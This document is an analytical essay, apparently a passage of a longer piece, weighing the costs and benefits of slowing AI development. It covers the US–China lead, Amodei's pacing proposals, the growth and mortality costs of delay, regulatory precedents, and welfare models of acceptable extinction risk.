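Some people sympathetic to progress studies had already begun to take a slowdown seriously. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, favors continued AI progress and had long doubted that government would do much to delay it. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (August 2, 2026), he cited the failure to regulate social media, AI's enormous promise, political polarization, the administration's limited ability to carry out a major governance effort, and competition with China. These are reasons to expect that governments will not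 slow AI, but they don't show that it would be impossible. However, more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help them pace development. Pethokoukis wondered whether such letters, together with warnings from chief executives, opposition to data centers, and the OpenAI incident, might produce a slowdown. He also noted that forecasts on Metaculus and Kalshi for the arrival of human-level AI had been moving later, and suggested that forecasters might already be expecting a slowdown.

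A week after Amodei's first essay, Cowen's co-blogger quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at length in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026). Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization, and he challenged people who had not changed their minds to explain why. Tabarrok added no comment, and Aaronson takes no position in the passage on how fast AI should be developed.

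### How much time the American lead allows

The strength of the China argument depends on the policy it opposes. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and Chinese companies keep moving at their present speed. If the United States paused for six months, it would still be six months ahead, but China would catch up halfway through a two-year pause. If the United States instead ran at half speed, China would draw level after two years, when American AI would be as advanced as it would otherwise have been after one. Either way, the United States can gain at most 12 months, the length of its lead, without falling behind. Unlike a pause, running at half speed would give safety researchers newer models to study in the meantime.

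The American lead lasts longer if China slows down too. If limits on chip exports held Chinese companies to three-quarters of their normal speed, the United States could run at half speed for four years and gain two years of extra time, while its lead shrank by one year. Chinese companies might also slow down without new restrictions if they make some of their progress by copying American work. An agreement that held both countries to the same pace would preserve the lead while it lasted. Cowen's argument is therefore strong against a long halt by the United States alone and much weaker against a short slowdown. To oppose a verified agreement, he would have to argue that the two governments could never reach one or that China would cheat.

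In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He wanted legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. He also wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His view on China is close to Cowen's, but he concludes that the United States should use some of its lead to slow down.

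The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied the next day that this would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

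The main disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If another year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States might get that time from its lead and from restrictions on China. If alignment takes many years, only an agreement can provide enough time. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how much alignment work remains. The AI Futures plan also carries a risk, because in the example above, a six-month pause for negotiations would use up half of the 12-month lead and leave less time for a careful slowdown if the talks failed.

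Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted Amodei's view that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He criticized Anthropic, arguing that it encourages its competitors to race by racing to stay in front. Amodei conceded part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field," but maintained that a leading company is better placed to pull the others toward safer practices.

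By then, diplomacy had also gone a little further than Cowen had thought possible in 2023. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline requires much less than a verified limit on training, under which each country would have to let the other check what its companies were doing.

The domestic slowdowns under discussion were also modest. One proposal in the second essay would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that applying this rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic had committed to try a 14-day version. Lifland and his colleagues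 expected this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Postponing the start of a model's main training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and its builders thought the last figure was slightly too low.

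## What would slowing AI cost?

How much people would lose from a slowdown depends on how long it lasts and what AI would have done for them in that time.

Cowen expects AI to change nearly everything, but he does not expect explosive growth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported his forecast that AI would raise American growth from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent, far below the 20 or 40 percent that some people in Silicon Valley predict. His forecast is lower because he expects government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, which make up 40 to 50 percent of the economy, to adjust very slowly. He still thinks the extra half a percentage point would matter a great deal, because it could keep the $39 trillion federal debt manageable. In the long run he also expects longer lives and better medicine.

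### The price of a year

Cowen's forecast implies a cost for delay, although the arithmetic here is not his. Suppose AI would permanently raise annual growth from 2 to 2.5 percent, and a pause postpones that increase by one year. The economy grows by 2 percent instead of 2.5 percent for that year, then grows as fast as it would have anyway. Dividing 1.02 by 1.025 gives 0.995, so output is about 0.5 percent lower in every later year. In an economy of $32 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, that is more than $150 billion a year. The loss is large in dollars, but it delays reaching any given level of income by only about ten weeks.

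If AI would instead raise growth to 30 percent, the same calculation leaves output about 22 percent lower in every later year, and people reach each level of income about 11 months late. Under Cowen's modest forecast, a short pause therefore causes only a small loss in measured growth. His argument is stronger against long delays, because the gap in output keeps widening for as long as growth stays lower. On his numbers, a 20-year delay would leave later output about 9 percent lower, and a permanent ban would leave it 39 percent lower after a century.

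People who expect 30 percent growth have a stronger economic case against even a short pause, but they probably also have more reason to fear AI. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same futures where it raises living standards most.

American public debt is about 1.2 times annual output, so an economy 0.5 percent smaller would raise that ratio by about 0.6 percentage points, before counting lost tax revenue. Cowen's hope that the debt will stabilize depends on growth staying higher for decades, which a one-year delay would barely affect. Faster growth may also raise interest rates, which would offset some of the benefit.

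Medicine is different because people who die during a delay do not get the benefits later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on existential risk, puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, postponing that by a year would lead to around 6 million more deaths. The true figure could be much higher or lower. Bostrom expects the medical gains from AI short of superintelligence to come slowly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials. If AI already finds promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them, a year's delay in finding more does less harm.

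### What nuclear power and drug approval show

Progress writers have better evidence that long delays do harm. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. Crawford has written sympathetically about one explanation, that regulators require companies to keep radiation exposure as low as they reasonably can. Whenever nuclear power gets cheaper, companies can afford more protection, and regulators can demand it. Meanwhile, utilities went on burning coal, which kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution. But licensing was only one cause. Electricity demand began growing much more slowly in the 1970s, and utilities had already canceled dozens of planned reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

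The record on drugs is also mixed. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. For the rest of the decade, fewer than half as many new drugs reached the market each year as in the 1950s, although the decline began before the law. Tabarrok has long argued that the Food and Drug Administration is too cautious because the public sees the victims of a bad drug but not the people who die waiting for a good one. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days in January 2020, but Americans couldn't get it outside a trial until December, by which time more than 300,000 of them had died of the disease. But the agency had also kept the American market free of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

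These cases are good evidence that caution can kill people without anyone noticing, and that restrictions can last for decades. They are less useful for estimating how much people would lose from a global AI pause. When Americans stopped ordering reactors, France built enough of them to supply most of its electricity, so anyone could see what the United States was missing. American doctors can likewise learn from a drug that Europeans approve first. Under a global pause, no country would show the others what they had given up, and nobody could import the benefits. People would therefore lose more from a global pause than from a local ban of the same length, and the losses would be harder to see.

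A pause by the United States alone would be closer to the nuclear case, with the added problem of competition with China. But either kind of AI pause would let people keep the models they already have, and most current proposals are for delays far shorter than 34 years. The nuclear record is most worrying as evidence that a pause could last much longer than planned. Bostrom lists the same danger among the ways a pause could go wrong, warning that a brief moratorium might become a lasting ban without anyone formally making it permanent.

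### One dial or many

Some of the cost that progress writers fear is cultural. If a campaign to stop AI succeeded, people might become more willing to reject other technologies, and a society that expects little growth might fight harder over what it has. Mowshowitz tried to reconstruct this view in *The Dial of Progress*, an essay he discussed with Russ Roberts on EconTalk (2023). He was puzzled that Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, whom he considers highly intelligent, made what he thought were very weak arguments about AI risk. He theorized that they think public debate cannot handle fine distinctions, so society in effect has a single dial for progress, and any warning about AI turns it down for housing, energy and medicine too.

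As evidence, Mowshowitz recalled an exchange from March 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed letting small groups deliberately infect themselves with COVID while in isolation. Cowen replied that in practice this would mean letting the virus spread, because governments could send the public only very blunt messages.

Mowshowitz thinks the theory is partly true, and he favors almost as much progress as possible. But he also thinks people can favor building nearly everything and still restrict the most dangerous AI research. COVID policy did become more precise in places, such as on masks and outdoor gatherings, and he credits the people who kept insisting on the details. He proposed a trade in which AI risk advocates would campaign harder for progress in other fields, while progress advocates would help design narrow protections against extinction.

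History gives some support to each view. Fear of nuclear weapons probably made people more afraid of nuclear power. But the Asilomar restrictions on genetic engineering did not turn society against biotechnology. Governments relaxed the rules within a few years, and American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982. The industry could study its safety question and had an early chance to show that the worst fears were wrong. A pause on AI would need similar conditions to avoid becoming permanent.

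Members of the progress movement hold different positions. Crawford treats safety as one of the things progress produces. Cars, for example, became safer because engineers added seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, which took work but did not require anyone to stop making cars. He wants people to take AI's dangers seriously too, and to look for solutions while development continues. Pethokoukis puts more weight on growth. In his 2023 book *The Conservative Futurist*, he blames part of the slowdown since the early 1970s on regulation and on a culture that became afraid of the future, and he wants Americans to accept more risk in return for faster progress. Hanson, a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason, goes further and is willing to see machines replace biological humans because he regards the machines as our descendants, though Mowshowitz would call that extinction.

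### How much risk is the growth worth?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a model to compare a world that grows at 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over the main decisions. They think explosive growth would require such a takeover, because human decisions would otherwise slow the economy. If AI raises growth to 30 percent, people discount the future at 3 percent a year, and their risk aversion is 1.5, developing AI is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. The paper lists nine views of the risk, and only the one it associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun falls below that limit.

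The limit is so low because each increase in consumption adds less welfare than the one before, while extinction destroys all welfare. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year's welfare in the model is 2 − 2/√C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the least a person needs to survive, so welfare can never exceed 2 however rich people become. The published results imply that C is about 47,000 today, which means people already have 99.5 percent of the greatest possible welfare and AI can add at most the remaining half a percent.

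That starting point is questionable because it implies that a year of life is worth about 430 times what a person consumes in a year. Jones instead uses the value that Americans appear to put on their own lives, about $250,000 per year of life, or six times annual consumption. If we use Jones's figure and keep the same growth, discounting and risk aversion, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. A higher figure than Jones's could still be right for humanity as a whole, because extinction also prevents future generations. Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population.

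Risk aversion matters just as much. In Jones's main example, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9 percent. With risk aversion close to 1, it is 35 percent, because welfare keeps rising with consumption without nearing any practical limit. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average, the acceptable risk at risk aversion of 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent, because extra years of life do not lose their value in the model as extra consumption does.

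Bostrom takes this reasoning further and counts only the people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

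He concludes that delay is sometimes worthwhile. When he assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is often zero if the risk starts low, and usually less than ten years if it starts higher. He often favors an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers may learn fastest once they have the finished system to study.

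One objection to Bostrom's argument is that it leaves out everyone not yet born. He acknowledges this, and cites his own earlier work showing that very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay lowers existential risk. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced his abstract without comment, but his argument is in tension with Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments*, which depends on giving future people great weight. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

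Most of the limits above apply to a choice between building AI now and never building it. A one-year delay gives up much less, so a much smaller reduction in risk can justify it. The last column below follows from the models' formulas, but neither Jones nor Bostrom reports it.

| Model and assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is never building AI | Reduction in extinction risk that would justify a one-year delay, at most |
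|---|---|---|
| Jones, risk aversion of 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Jones, the same, with half the death rate | 29% | 0.6 points |
| Jones, risk aversion near 1, 10% growth | 35% | 0.7 points |
| Bostrom, people now alive, no discounting | 97% | 2.4 points |

Bostrom's figure is the highest partly because in his model 2.5 percent of people die each year before superintelligence arrives. His own count of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, a one-year delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.7 points, close to the results from Jones's model. The models' results differ enormously on whether to build AI at all, but much less on how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk.

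Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it. That reduction of one percentage point is enough to justify the delay in all of Jones's cases. If the risk is 1 percent, the same research removes only 0.1 points, and going ahead is the better choice under every model in the table. Someone who is confident that the danger is tiny can therefore oppose even a short pause, but needs an argument for that confidence.

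### During a pause

The cost of a pause also depends on what it covers. A narrow pause could stop only AI that improves AI, such as systems that do AI research or design chips, and leave people free to use existing models and train specialized ones for biology, mathematics or materials science. Companies might then move researchers and computing power into those fields, and medicine could even advance faster for a while. Over a longer period, medicine would probably advance less than it would have without a pause, because the general models researchers rely on would improve more slowly. A narrow pause would also be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to look closely at a company's data and training tasks to tell a biology model from one that could help build its own successor. A powerful biology model might also help someone make a weapon.

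AI still poses some danger during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the risk of training a stronger model, which stops during a pause, from the risk of using current models, which continues every month. Computing power may also keep growing. In Gan's main scenario, it doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

Under those assumptions, a pause could backfire. In Gan's scenario, AI advances in 18 months from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. If a company paused for a year at the start and then returned to its usual habits, it would have four times as much computing power and would make the same progress in about 11 months. The pause would delay the final systems by only about five months. If the company did no safety research during the pause, it would also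 have seven fewer months to do it before those systems arrived, and could easily end up with more risk than if it had never paused.

Regulators could prevent this by limiting how much computing power goes into stronger models after the pause. A company that started a year late could follow its original timetable with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the company puts all its computing power into safety research before it resumes development, and everything it can spare afterward. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's unusually pessimistic judgments, not from measurements.

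Under the plan, customers would get no AI services for the first two years and would lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, another version would need only seven and a half months of safety work before development resumed, and customers would lose about 4 percent.
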